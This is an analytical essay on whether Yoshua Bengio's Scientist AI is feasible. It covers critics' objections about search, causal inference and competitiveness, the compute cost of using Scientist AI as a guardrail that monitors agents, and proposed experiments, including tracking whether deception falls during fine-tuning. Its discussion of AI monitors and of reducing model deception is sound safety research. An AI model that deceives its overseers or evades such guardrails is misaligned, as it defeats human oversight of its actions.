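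The argument has some force, but it assumes that people working on weight posteriors had a strong reason to solve the search problem, and often they didn't. Many modes in a network's weights are copies that compute the same function, so finding more of them doesn't improve anything. Methods that cover one mode also already do well on the usual tests for fine-tuned language models. Researchers can neglect a problem because solving it wouldn't improve their benchmark results, so the lack of a solution is weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

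Together, the arguments favour the weak reading, with a likelihood ratio slightly above 1 for the full design. A reader who gives more importance to the missing search methods could reasonably put the ratio at 1 or just below. The strong reading applies only to someone whose main doubt was about the compute required, and little published criticism of Scientist AI concerns compute.

### What critics of Scientist AI doubt

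The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes the most detailed objections to feasibility. It argues that actively seeking out information is the best way to do science, so a system that isn't allowed to explore will always trail laboratories whose systems can. It also objects that nobody can deduce the correct causal model from data without causal assumptions or actions, and that a formal language for describing reality may be impossible to construct. The post is positive about the short-term plan to fine-tune a model to anticipate what could go wrong with a request.

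The point about causation is statistically correct, but it doesn't show that the inference is impossible. One commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could also learn from records of what happened after any agent took an action. A dataset containing many experiments would settle many causal questions, and an accurate posterior would stay spread across the possible answers to the rest.

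The remaining objection is that Scientist AI may be less competitive, because a system that waits for other people's experiments may learn more slowly than one that runs its own. Bengio answers that a good Predictor can estimate how much an experiment would teach, so engineers could build an agent around it to choose experiments, with a guardrail to reject harmful ones. That may work, but part of the solution would then depend on a system that nobody has built either.

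This worry is older than the current design. *AI Scientists* (Bengio, 2023) proposed an early version of the idea, and a forum user then compared it to past proposals for "tool AI", systems that only answer questions. The user recommended the writer Gwern's essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" as the best response.

Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, reports that some critics also think the approach might be less solid in practice than on paper. Another concern is that it might arrive too late to matter, because frontier models are advancing quickly and are so expensive to match. Wiblin estimated that adding an equally capable Scientist AI as a monitor would roughly double the computing cost, and Bengio agreed. Bengio thought that a guardrail might need less computation than the agent it checks because its task is narrower. But he also wants the guardrail to be at least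 as smart as the agent, which limits how much computation the narrower task could save.

Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model of the same size, because it would reason in explicit steps and learn causal mechanisms that stay the same when circumstances change. When Wiblin asked why AI companies weren't investing in it, Bengio said that they hadn't yet seen the mathematics and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. The mathematics has been public since July 2026, so his first reason will become less convincing if the companies continue to ignore the approach.

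Wiblin also raised a doubt about scoring. The system would learn what a factual statement is mostly from proofs, programs and scientific measurements, and that understanding might fail in psychology or politics. Bengio replied that the likely failure is a lack of confidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. A guardrail could still work with such probabilities, though it might block many harmless actions. Bengio's reply doesn't rule out a worse failure, in which the system attaches the wrong meaning to a latent statement and becomes confident about it.

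A better variational optimizer wouldn't answer any of these objections. The people who have published doubts about Scientist AI worry about search, scoring or competition, so for them progress on weight posteriors is weak evidence of feasibility at best. But these doubts come from only a podcast and a few forum posts, which may leave out statisticians who dismissed the idea as needing too much compute and never wrote about it.

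### Results that would count for more

A more informative experiment would test a claim that people doubt, and would probably fail if the claim were false. To test search, researchers could check whether a neural sampler approaches a known posterior over long theories as it gets more computation. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues predicted that only computation, not data, would limit such a network's accuracy.

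It is hard to find long theories whose posterior can be computed exactly. Suppose fifty towns lie along a river, each with the officer's four theories, and a contaminated well makes contamination in the next town downstream more likely. There are about $10^{30}$ combined theories, but each town depends directly only on its neighbours, so a short program can compute the exact probabilities by working down the river one town at a time. The sampler would receive the records as text, without this shortcut. Researchers would give the sampler ten times more computation, then ten times more again, and check whether its error kept falling. They would also go from five towns to fifty and measure how quickly the computation needed grows.

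A sampler might do well here only because the towns resemble one another. A harder version would add one theory unlike the rest, that visitors to a single festival carried the fever to all fifty towns, and arrange the records so that this theory has a posterior probability of 0.5. The exact calculation would need only one more term. A sampler that never generated the festival theory could still match the relative probabilities of all the others, so only a comparison with the exact answer would reveal the omission.

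Suppose, again only for illustration, that a sampler would pass the harder version with probability 0.5 if Scientist AI is feasible and 0.05 if it isn't. Success would then raise the probability of feasibility from 0.30 to 0.81, and failure would lower it to 0.18. We would learn more from one such experiment than from any number of further results about the compute needed to train weight posteriors.

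Researchers could test search on real science by training the system from scratch only on records from before a known discovery, then checking whether its Explainer proposes the idea. They couldn't start from a pretrained language model, because its training data would already describe the discovery.

Scoring needs its own tests. In a simulated world, researchers could compare the system's estimated likelihoods with the true ones and check whether the errors add up as records accumulate. For claims that can't be simulated, Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of nearly identical queries, such as whether the market is a source and whether a resident said it is. They would also check that answers respect contradiction and entailment, and include subjects where the training data mostly report what people said. The tests would be most convincing on questions whose answers researchers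 know but the system has never seen.

LawZero's planned experiments address competition most directly. Bengio described two of them to 80,000 Hours. In one, the team would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare each with an ordinary open model of the same size and training data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger pretrained model with the new objective and track whether deception falls as training continues. The results would matter because the 2026 paper argues that a good Predictor could in principle match a language model's next-word predictions, but acknowledges that nobody has verified this with current training methods.

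LawZero found that most of the open models it tried lost points on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had overfitted them to those benchmarks. A drop in scores in the fine-tuning experiment would therefore not show that the Scientist AI objective makes a model less capable. A fair comparison would fine-tune a second copy of the model for just as long with an ordinary objective and test both on new questions.

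Research on weight posteriors could also supply more diagnostic evidence if it addressed the search problem. Researchers could calculate a reference posterior for a small transformer trained on Wang and Murfet's bracket strings, then check whether a method that uses little compute gives each of the two rules its correct share of the probability. If the method also worked with many rules, including ones that no training run found, the pessimist about search would have a reason to change her mind.
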